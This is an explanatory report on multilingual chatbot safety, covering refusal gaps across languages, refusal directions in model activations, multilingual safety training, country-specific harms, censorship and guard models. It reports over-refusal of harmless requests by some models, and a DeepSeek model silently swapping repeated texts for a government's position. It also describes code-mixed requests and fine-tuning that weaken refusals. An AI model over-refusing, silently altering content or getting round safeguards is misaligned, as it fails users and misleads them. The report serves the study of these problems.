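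Safety tuning also relies on *preference training*, in which a person marks the better of two answers to a request and the model learns from many such pairs. Few pairs about safety exist outside English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. A provider can translate English pairs by machine, but *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that such translations are often faulty in low-resource languages and that preference training is sensitive to faults. Translation quality explained little of the gaps in Zhang and colleagues' tests of finished models, but a faulty translation can do more damage in training because it changes the model.

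Many providers use the human comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and scores the main model's answers during safety tuning. Lucas and colleagues report that multilingual reward models pick the better of two answers 63–66% of the time in high-resource languages but 49–50% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. The main model slowly improves when the reward model is right 65% of the time, but not when it is right half the time, because the right and wrong choices cancel out.

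That would explain a great deal, but the figure rests mainly on Shen and colleagues' experiment, and Lucas and colleagues say it needs independent replication. *M-RewardBench* (2024), which tested reward models in 23 languages, supports the general pattern, with significantly worse judgements outside English, especially in languages with few resources. Both studies are from 2024, and we can learn little from them about the reward models that OpenAI or Anthropic use now.

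These causes also can't explain why some models are least safe in English, as Grok was in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama-3.3-70B likewise gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of one set of requests in English but only 5.3% on average in translation.

### Reading refusal from a model's activations

Researchers can look for the refusal itself inside an open model. As a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and one such list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers record the points for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

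refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result is an arrow from the harmless group to the harmful group. A safety-tuned model usually refuses requests that lie far along this arrow.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared these arrows in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel, so a model doesn't seem to learn refusal separately for each language. When they strengthened the English arrow inside Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the share of harmful requests it answered fell to zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where it fell from 58% to 28%.

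If the internal direction that produces refusals is the same across languages, something else must explain why refusals fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are distinct and near 0 when they overlap. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German.

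This can only be part of the explanation. German had the lowest of those scores, yet Llama answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, compared with 82.9% in Yoruba, which scored higher. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. That may be right, but it means the score is a poor guide to which languages are at risk.

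Code-mixing, or combining languages in one request, may weaken the signal in another way. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises the group's earlier experiments, in which the unsafe answer rate rose from about 9% in English to 69% when the same requests mixed languages. The models gave less weight to the words that signalled danger and more to the harmless words around them. A correction that restored the weight of the words signalling danger recovered about 80% of the lost safety. This matters to a bank with Hindi-speaking customers, many of whom routinely code-mix.

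### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English refusal signal in four African languages. They machine-translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each request with local expressions and settings but the same harmful intent. Comparing the two versions helps show whether a failure comes from the language or the cultural setting.

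For each language, the researchers calculated the arrow from harmless to harmful requests and asked how much of the English arrow it contained:

retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two arrows and adding the results. Suppose the English arrow is (4, 0) and the Hausa arrow is (1, 3). The top of the fraction is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the bottom is 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16, so the retained share is 25%. The share is low because the Hausa arrow, though almost as long as the English one, points mostly in a different direction.

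The main results cover 12 combinations of model and language, using versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5. The retained share was below 10% in 11 of them, and in six of those it was slightly negative for the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Local wording never changed the share by much more than three percentage points, so most of the loss seems to come from the language rather than the cultural setting.

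Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the meaning of the requests but don't connect it to refusal. They cite the arrows for the literal and localised versions, which pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions are in the same language and both arrows start from the same harmless requests. The arrows could therefore look alike even if the model represented the topic only roughly.

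Better evidence is a case in which Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. But the native speakers who read the answers judged Mistral's understanding weak in all four languages. They also found a lot of repetition, sudden switches of language and corrupted Amharic script across the models. In many cases a model may not have understood the request at all, which would explain why the refusal signal was missing.

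Oppong and colleagues may also have missed some of the overlap between languages because of the layer they chose. Their main figures come from layer 16, while Wang and colleagues found the closest match between languages around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B.

All the models in the study have only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and their makers did not tune them for safety in African languages. Oppong and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and that larger models may differ. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on a closed model such as Claude or GPT because they have no access to its activations. They can only test its answers, which don't always follow the same pattern, as the Yoruba results for Gemini 2.0 Flash showed. The study is good evidence about small open models, and a company that uses one in Hausa should take it seriously,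 but it doesn't establish that frontier models have the same fault.

### Preference training in several languages

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. This avoids relying on a reward model that can't score Hausa answers accurately, but DPO still needs good pairs.

Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to test whether English pairs are enough. They took two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed and retrained them to refuse, using either English pairs alone or equal numbers of pairs in 12 European languages. The table gives the rates of unsafe answers. Its "lower-resource" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more digital text than Twi.

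| Model and languages | Meta's original release | Refusals removed | Retrained in English | Retrained in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, six high-resource | 2.0% | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama 8B, six lower-resource | 18.5% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 70B, six high-resource | 1.6% | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 70B, six lower-resource | 4.4% | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. Their results for the larger model support this, since 19.8% of its Slovenian answers were unsafe after English-only training. Their results for the smaller model don't, because English-only training made it safer in the lower-resource languages than training in all 12 languages did. The English training set was also only a twelfth the size of the multilingual one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages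 from that of more examples.

English-only training reduced the smaller model's share of answers in the user's own language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe, but it isn't much use to a Slovak speaker who doesn't read English. General knowledge scores barely changed in either model. Correctness of language fell most in the lower-resource languages.

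Zhao and colleagues' method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), uses a model's own English behaviour to teach it in other languages. It compares how probable the model finds a safe answer and an unsafe one to the same request:

gap = (log-probability of safe answer ÷ its length) − (log-probability of unsafe answer ÷ its length)

Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short and harmful answers are usually long. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. This means that in English, a typical token in the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as one in the unsafe answer, while in Bengali it was only about 4% more probable.

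The researchers translated 100 English pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. For every pair, they recorded the gap in English and then adjusted the model until the gap in the other language came close to it. A second part of the training kept the model's English activations near their original values. The quantity that the training makes as small as possible is

loss = (β × gap in target language − gap in English)² + (change in English activations)²

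where β is a fixed number that keeps the training stable.

On MultiJail, Llama's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% after ordinary DPO on the same pairs. In Bengali it fell from 49.5% to 12.4%, and in Swahili from 37.8% to 10.8%. Gemma-2-9B started with a lower rate and improved less, from 11.0% to 6.8%. Llama lost less than one point on a multilingual knowledge test and gained more than four on multilingual mathematics. The results are impressive for so little data, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on larger models.

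MPO depends on a target language in which the model is already safe. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one, Llama's average unsafe answer rate rose to 58.2%. Using English as the target might therefore train a model like Grok to give unsafe answers in other languages.

### Consistency training and shared safety neurons

Another approach trains a model to treat the same request alike in every language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes one such method, Multi-Lingual Consistency, by Bu and colleagues. It gives the model one request in several languages and penalises differences in the directions of the resulting activations, in the same training step as the usual safety tuning. The method needs translated requests but no model answers in the new languages, so it is easy to extend. The review reports that safety transfers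 better between languages, although the consistency penalty only makes the model equally safe across them.

A more targeted method changes only the parts of a model that matter for safety across languages. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran safe and unsafe requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali through three small open models. For each language, they picked the 5,000 internal units, or *neurons*, that responded most distinctively to unsafe requests. They kept only the neurons that appeared on all six lists (0.12% of those examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B). They then trained the models on harmful requests paired with safe answers, changing only the output of those neurons.

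| Model and training | Unsafe answer rate | General knowledge | Multilingual mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 26.5% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrestricted training | 4.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shared neurons only | 5.3% | 67.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 16.4% | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrestricted training | 5.5% | 71.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, shared neurons only | 7.5% | 72.4% | 58.0% |

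Unrestricted training made the models slightly safer but much worse at mathematics. Restricted training avoided nearly all of that loss. It also helped in five languages, including Javanese, that Xie and colleagues had not used to find the neurons. Llama's average rate of unsafe answers in those five fell from 18.7% to 4.8%.

Xie and colleagues also report better average results than MPO, but the comparison is unreliable because the two sets of results probably come from different test conditions. Their MPO figures for individual languages on Llama match Zhao and colleagues' published ones to two decimal places, but their rate for the original Llama in English is 9.8%, while Zhao and colleagues' is 14.6%.

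Several related methods need little or no training:

- *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looks for neurons that English shares with one other language at a time. It does still train the model, but freezes everything except the English safety neurons.
- *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a small change to the model directly, so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produce activations more like those of harmful English ones. Losses in mathematics and knowledge were usually small.
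- *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) copies parts of a safe English model into a version of the model specialised in another language.
- Banerjee and colleagues describe adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen separately for each of ten languages, with general ability preserved.

Knowledge and mathematics tests don't detect over-refusal, which is a serious omission when the training examples consist only of refusals.

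*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a method that removes the harmful words from a request, translates what remains, and fills the blanks with either harmful or harmless words. Each harmful request gets a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. The resulting training set has more than a million requests in 44 languages, and training on it made models both safer and less prone to over-refusal. Fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the apparent over-refusal may be sensible caution.

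### When a product company tunes a model itself

Training can also undo refusals by accident. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that tuning on a new language weakened refusals even when all the training text was harmless. This happened in both an open model and a closed one tuned through its provider. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect after training on school mathematics, sentiment labelling and computer code. It treats the loss as a kind of forgetting, in which new training overwrites old, and adapts methods for teaching a model new tasks without erasing earlier ones.

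This is a problem for companies that localise models, because training meant to serve Hindi speakers better may leave them less protected. Suppose a bank downloads an open model and trains it on thousands of ordinary Hindi support chats. The published refusal rates for the original model no longer apply. The bank needs to test the tuned model again, in English as well as Hindi, and it would be wise to include refusals and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data. It can also choose its other examples more carefully. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the examples that change a model's parameters most do the most damage to its safety. Leaving these out preserved much more of the safety tuning, and the model still learned its new task about as well.

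A company that rents a closed model has far fewer options. MPO, consistency training, neuron-level tuning, weight editing and layer swapping all require access to the model's parameters, and strengthening a refusal direction requires access to its activations. If the provider offers tuning, the company can submit its own examples of refusals in Hindi, but it takes on the risk that Upadhayay and Behzadan describe. Otherwise it can change the system prompt, switch to a model that refuses better in Hindi, press the provider to fix the problem, or add a guard model.

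### Whether better training can be enough

Lucas and colleagues argue that safety tuning after the main training phase is "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages, because reward models give no useful signal in them. They want providers to build safety into the main phase, and speakers of each language to help decide what counts as harmful. They also want companies to publish unsafe answer rates and false refusal rates for every language, and regulators to require this. Part of their concern is political, because at least 22 countries mandate automated moderation, and a system that blocks legitimate speech in a minority language can be used for censorship.

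Lucas and colleagues' technical argument is weaker than their political one. To support it, they tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. After training on dialect examples, accuracy rose to about 97% and the gap shrank to 0.2 points or less. They emphasise that the miss rate was still 5.6 to 6.4 points higher for speakers of six dialects. This is a real disadvantage, but the experiment mostly shows that further training works.

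They also cite a 78–89% reduction in harm from building safety into the main training phase. The figure comes from Üstün and colleagues' 2024 paper on the Aya model, whose title describes Aya as "an instruction finetuned" model. That suggests this gain came from later training too. Their paper opens with failures in Javanese that it attributes to GPT-5, but the source it cites is Shen and colleagues' 2024 study, which predates GPT-5.

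The results from MPO and shared neurons count against the claim that later training can't work, at least in Bengali and Swahili. Some newer open models also refuse evenly across far more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports a test covering 60 languages, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of one set of harmful requests in English and an average of 0.4% in translation. It refused 3.5% of the matching harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was just as safe but refused 31.8% of the harmless requests, while Olmo-3.1-32B, another recent open model, gave no unsafe answers in English but 13.7% in translation. These results show that current methods can avoid large gaps between languages, though not which stage of training made the difference.

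Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what a model should refuse. Zhao and colleagues regard safety guidelines as universal, so they think it reasonable to apply English standards to other languages. Lucas and colleagues accept universal rules for the most serious harms, such as help with weapons, but want communities to define local harms, such as caste-based slurs. Banerjee and colleagues combine the two approaches by adjusting small parts of the model for each language and training on judgements from people in the cultures concerned. This substantially reduced culturally harmful answers without making the models less useful.

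Lucas and colleagues have a stronger case here, because copying English refusals into Hindi does not address local harms. Someone who knows the place has to identify those harms before a provider can train on them or a product company can write a rule against them.

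## Harms that depend on the country

Even a model that refused equally well in every language could cause *local harms*, which depend on a country's own laws, politics, customs or institutions. There are four main kinds:

- **Insults and stereotypes known only locally.** A tester asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave them a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name respectively, in line with local prejudices. The example comes from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), by the city-state's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A foreign reviewer might see nothing wrong with it.
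- **Advice made dangerous by local institutions.** "Go to the police" is good advice in Spain for someone facing blackmail over a same-sex relationship. Where such relationships are a crime, the police might arrest the victim. Advice to asylum seekers carries similar risks.
- **Content that is unlawful in one country.** A poem mocking a king is ordinary satire in some monarchies and a crime in others.
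- **Correct answers that differ by country.** The emergency number is 911 in the United States and 112 in Poland.

Usually only the unlawful content calls for a refusal. The blackmail victim and the person in Poland need a different answer, and refusing to help them would also fail them.

Tests translated from English miss most of these harms, so Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) included harmful text originally written in each of 12 languages in *LinguaSafe* and consulted local laws. *SafeWorld* (2024) contains 2,342 questions based on the cultural and legal rules of 50 countries. A model trained with its method gave more precise answers about such rules than GPT-4o, which shows that models can learn local rules that have been written down.

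### Answers for the wrong country

The clearest evidence concerns facts such as emergency numbers, where the right answer is not in dispute. Researchers posed as users in a suicidal crisis and checked which emergency numbers chatbots gave them. Most of the numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number. Scienceline reports that none of the 29 chatbots responded adequately overall. Only five were general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the results apply more to specialised mental health apps than to the leading models.

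Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends. They asked each question in 12 languages without naming a country, and calculated

US bias = share of replies that contain the American answer − share expected by coincidence

Some countries share an answer with the United States, so the bias measure subtracts the matches expected by coincidence. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so "21" is a correct reply to an Indonesian speaker. In languages other than English, 50% of replies gave the American answer, compared with 26% expected by coincidence, so the average bias was 24 percentage points. Across models, it ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

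Much of this bias is only a nuisance. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one unnecessarily. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, which is much more serious if the question is about the law or an emergency.

Models also had a higher US bias after the training that turns them into assistants, which includes safety tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues suspect that this training replaces local detail with a uniform, "safe" style. But the trained models spread their answers more evenly among countries that share a language, so the higher US bias may only mean that they listed more countries, including the United States.

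A company's own instructions to the model can make the problem worse. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) put 60 questions on topics such as unemployment insurance to seven models in English and Chinese, again without naming a country. In English, the models often kept their answers general. When the system prompt required a single direct answer, they picked one country's rules, usually those of a country suggested by the language of the question. Many support chatbots are told to be brief and direct, which could turn a cautious answer into a confident one about the wrong country.

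### Problems that the user doesn't mention

People often don't know they are about to break a local rule, so they don't ask about it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such problems unprompted. It included 100 everyday requests for each of ten countries, each with a culturally or legally sensitive detail. In one request, a Turkish user plans to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. A model passed if it showed that it had noticed the problem, for instance by warning the user. Native speakers helped select the requests, and an LLM judge agreed with human reviewers on 87.6% of a sample of answers.

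The researchers also tested the same models on disguised harmful requests adapted to each country.

| Model | Unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests | Local sensitivities noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

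Avoiding unsafe answers and detecting local sensitivities seem to be separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never gave an unsafe answer but missed nearly a third of the sensitivities, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most but gave unsafe answers far more often. The rates of unsafe answers are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary use, because Choi and colleagues kept only requests that had already succeeded against other models. Those models came from OpenAI and Google, which may have disadvantaged the two companies' newer models.

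On average, the ten leading models in the test detected 69.5% of the sensitivities in the United States, 38.5% in Türkiye and 37.7% in India. Lack of knowledge explains only part of these failures, because the models identified the problem 83.2% of the time when asked about the sensitive act directly, but 49.9% of the time when the act was a detail in a longer request. Buying a locally made model does not easily solve the problem, since most of the 27 that Choi and colleagues tested detected fewer than 15% of the sensitivities.

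Many of these failures would cause embarrassment rather than injury. Only five of the 20 sensitivities for each country concern the law, and the rest cover matters such as gifts, food and forms of address. A bank's chatbot would seldom encounter most of them. But the usual tests can also miss more serious cases. Banerjee and colleagues describe an evaluation covering subjects such as migration, religion and corruption across 11 cultures. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local reviewers judged insensitive or harmful.

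### Stereotypes in nine Asian countries

Singapore's challenge brought together people who know local prejudices well. In November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine countries, including China, India, Indonesia and Japan. Another 308 people took part online in December. They tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 and Singapore's own SEA-LION.

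The experts first decided which prejudices mattered most in their countries. Those from India chose caste, religion and gender, and those from South Korea included physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts included age, because age prejudice there tends to be against the young. A test written for American users would probably leave out several of these.

The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users and not to trick the models. The in-person participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them. Of these, 86.1% took only a single message. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean region has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. The online round added 1,887 accepted cases.

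Reviewers agreed that 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages were biased, compared with 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in regional languages, but warns that the participants' language skills may have affected the results. The evidence for weaker safeguards is weak, because the percentages only measure how often reviewers agreed with participants who had already called an answer biased, and different reviewers graded the English and regional answers. Nobody counted the unbiased answers that participants didn't flag, so the challenge can't show how often any of the models produces a stereotype.

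Some accepted cases are also debatable. Many prompts forced the model to choose, such as by asking which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and IMDA suspects that models may simply have picked the first group mentioned. Participants earned points for each success, which rewarded such prompts. The challenge still shows that local experts can quickly find many examples of bias in ordinary use. But all the models tested are now old, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) tested for leaks of private data instead of repeating the exercise on newer models.

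### Antisemitism in Persian and English

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in Persian and English in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. ADL's *Lost in Translation* covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. The researchers put each question to each model ten times in each language and collected 800 answers. (The report gives the number of questions as eight, but 800 answers would require ten, and an appendix quotes the tenth.)

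ADL found that every model was less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a common derogatory Persian adjective. Gemini always pointed out that the word was antisemitic when answering in English, but rarely did so in Persian, where it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but one of its Persian answers rejected it only "in the strictest sense".

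ADL gives no rates, so it isn't clear how large the difference was. Its researchers compared the answers by reading them, relying on another Gemini model's translation for the Persian ones. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and the main quoted examples. Translation can easily make a firm sentence sound hesitant, or the reverse, so the finding about soft language is less certain than it would be if Persian speakers had graded every answer. ADL also wrote the questions for a hypothetical user who had come across conspiracy theories, so they don't represent ordinary use.

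ADL says it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, although native Persian speakers reviewed its questions and findings. Its press release of 8 July, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), makes its claims with fewer qualifications than the report, in which ADL accepts that many of the Persian answers reflect how people commonly use the language. Common use doesn't make the adjective harmless, though, and ADL suggests that even native speakers who label training data might overlook it because they hear it so often. A company that relies on local reviewers to define harm may therefore miss prejudices that most people in the country take for granted.

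Other differences don't depend on anyone's view of antisemitism. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. On 13 March, two weeks into the war, one of Claude's Persian answers stated that there was officially no direct war between the United States and Iran. ADL doesn't know why this happened. A Persian speaker in Los Angeles would presumably have received the same outdated answer as one in Tehran, so this part of the study is better evidence of a gap between languages than of local harm.

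### How Claude's values vary with language

A chatbot can also treat people differently in ways that no test for harmful answers would detect. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and arranged them along four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

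Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more politeness, humour and praise for users' ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Answers leaned most towards caution about risk in English and most towards doing what the user wanted in Arabic, but this balance varied less between languages than the balance between warmth and rigour.

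These are average tendencies, and the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's values. hilaryan (2026) overstates the pattern in *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter post on localisation, by writing that Claude, in Indonesian, just does what users ask without mentioning its own uncertainty. The labels may also be unreliable. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, produced them, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that it labels some languages differently.

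Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is desirable. Some of it may suit each language's conversational customs, and some may come from having less training data. One test is whether the user loses information. A warmer tone in Hindi is probably a good fit if the content stays the same. But if two bank customers described the same risky borrowing plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and only the Russian answer warned that the repayments would exceed the customer's income, the Hindi answer would be faulty, however polite it was. Anthropic's scales can't distinguish a warmer tone from lost information, because praise and missing corrections both move an answer towards warmth.

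### When local rules serve censorship

If companies adapt their chatbots to each country's rules, governments gain influence over what citizens can learn from those chatbots. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reports that OpenAI is developing a version for the United Arab Emirates with G42, a company whose chairman is the president's brother. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. According to one person who worked on the project, the country hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line. If a company accepted this as local sensitivity, it would be adopting the government's definition of harm.

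Researchers have tried to define censorship in ways that distinguish it from safety, but their definitions are too broad to settle which local rules are acceptable. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes censorship as refusal with a political or institutional side that keeps answers in line with laws and policies. A bank's rule against recommending unregistered savings schemes might fit that description. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, looks for topics that one model avoids because of its owner's policies but other models answer. This is a practical way to find political refusals, but it would also flag a sensible new safeguard that only one company had adopted.

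Laws against insulting a monarch (lèse-majesté laws) are a hard case because they put users in real danger and also protect the powerful from criticism. Choi and colleagues include them among the legal risks that a model should notice. If a tourist wants help writing a joke about the king, it is helpful to warn them that posting it online could lead to prison, whatever one thinks of the law. If a student asks what the king's critics say about his role in politics, a refusal would keep the student ignorant. An answer that flattered the king would be worse, because the student wouldn't know that anything was missing. If a third user asks for an insulting poem, the company that runs the product might itself break the law by supplying one. The law can therefore justify a warning or a limited refusal, but it can't justify misleading the student.

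One reply to the censorship objection is to judge local rules by international human rights standards. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) applies such standards, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to answers about political figures given in the six official languages of the United Nations. The Declaration protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, which gives a company grounds to answer the student. But those grounds don't protect the company's local staff from arrest, and the company may sometimes have to leave the country to respect the Declaration fully.

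Another response is to tell users what is missing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes open refusal from silent omission, which is harder for users to detect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that when researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat certain texts, it sometimes replaced them with the Chinese government's preferred position without indicating the change, which is even more deceptive than omission.

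OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises more openness than this. It commits the company to telling users, in each answer, what type of information it has left out for legal reasons and why. It also rules out changing "the substance or balance of facts" to suit a country, and bans any use of OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, the student will at least know to look elsewhere, and a chatbot for the general public can't simply repeat the monarchy's position.

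OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, limits localisation but makes an exception for legal compliance. Its disclosure commitments cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI merely encourages companies that build on its models to follow them, so a bank could omit information without telling anyone. A version made for a government's own use might also fall outside the commitments.

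Companies can also comply by applying a rule only in the country that has it and blocking only what the law forbids. That would allow the tourist's warning and, in most cases, the student's answer. But vague laws encourage companies to block too much. A company that can't tell where satire becomes an insult will be tempted to avoid the topic of the royal family altogether. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* calls it "collateral censorship" when a company suppresses lawful speech to avoid the risk of liability.

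These replies reduce the danger of censorship but don't remove it. Relying on default safeguards isn't neutral either, because a model comes with its provider's political limits. A company in Brazil that builds on DeepSeek may pass on Chinese restrictions to its customers, even though no Brazilian law requires them. The censorship objection supports keeping local rules few, specific and public more strongly than it supports having none.

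### Putting the country in the system prompt

A company usually knows which countries its product serves, so it could name the user's country in the system prompt and rely on a capable model to judge what is harmful there, instead of adding a guard model.

Models often contain more knowledge about a place than they use in their answers. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that named a culture with questions in the local language that didn't. Naming the culture generally led to better answers, especially from smaller models, and sometimes a single culturally specific word was enough. The study also examines whether such prompts make answers more uniform and stereotyped.

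Naming the country may not be enough, though. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that leading models could reliably infer a user's background from a conversation but didn't use it in their answers unless explicitly guided to think about it. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that models recognised far more sensitivities when asked about them directly. A system prompt might therefore work better if it tells the model to check for local laws and customs before answering.

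Some evidence weighs against relying on this. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on 14 cultural cases and found that naming the country didn't improve the results and slightly worsened some. But it ran each combination only once and didn't measure safety, so it is weak evidence. The crisis chatbots are more worrying because nearly half still failed to give the right emergency number when they had the user's location.

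The company should write out important facts and rules itself instead of hoping that the model will infer them. An Indian bank can put the emergency number and the name of the financial regulator in a few lines of instructions, next to its rule on savings schemes, but someone at the bank has to know the rules and keep them up to date. The bank also needs to choose the instructions by the customer's location, not language. French is an official language in 29 countries, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, so a prompt written for French speakers in general could easily lead the model to give someone in Haiti the law of France.

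## Guard models that cover many languages

A guard model gives the bank a second check that doesn't rely on the system prompt, but it adds little protection if it handles Hindi no better than the main model does.

### How a guard model reaches a decision

Recent guard models are mostly small language models that developers have trained further for this job. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025, comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model reads an instruction with the task and the harm categories, followed by the conversation. The model then labels the safety of the latest message or answer and names the category of any harm. For an answer, it also notes whether the main model refused, which can help a company avoid blocking polite refusals.

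Its categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts (including hate speech), politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. A ninth, for users' messages only, covers attempts to override the main model's instructions. The bank customer's question about a relative's account should count as non-violent crime, a category Microsoft's defaults leave out. The political category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, history and public figures, so a company that acts on it relies on Alibaba's view of what is false about a government.

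Some guard models give only a label, while others give a probability of harm, and the company chooses the threshold, such as 0.5, above which a message is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless messages. *PGuard* (2026) describes another Alibaba guard that allows a separate threshold for each category, so a bank could flag possible self-harm at a low probability and insults only at a high one.

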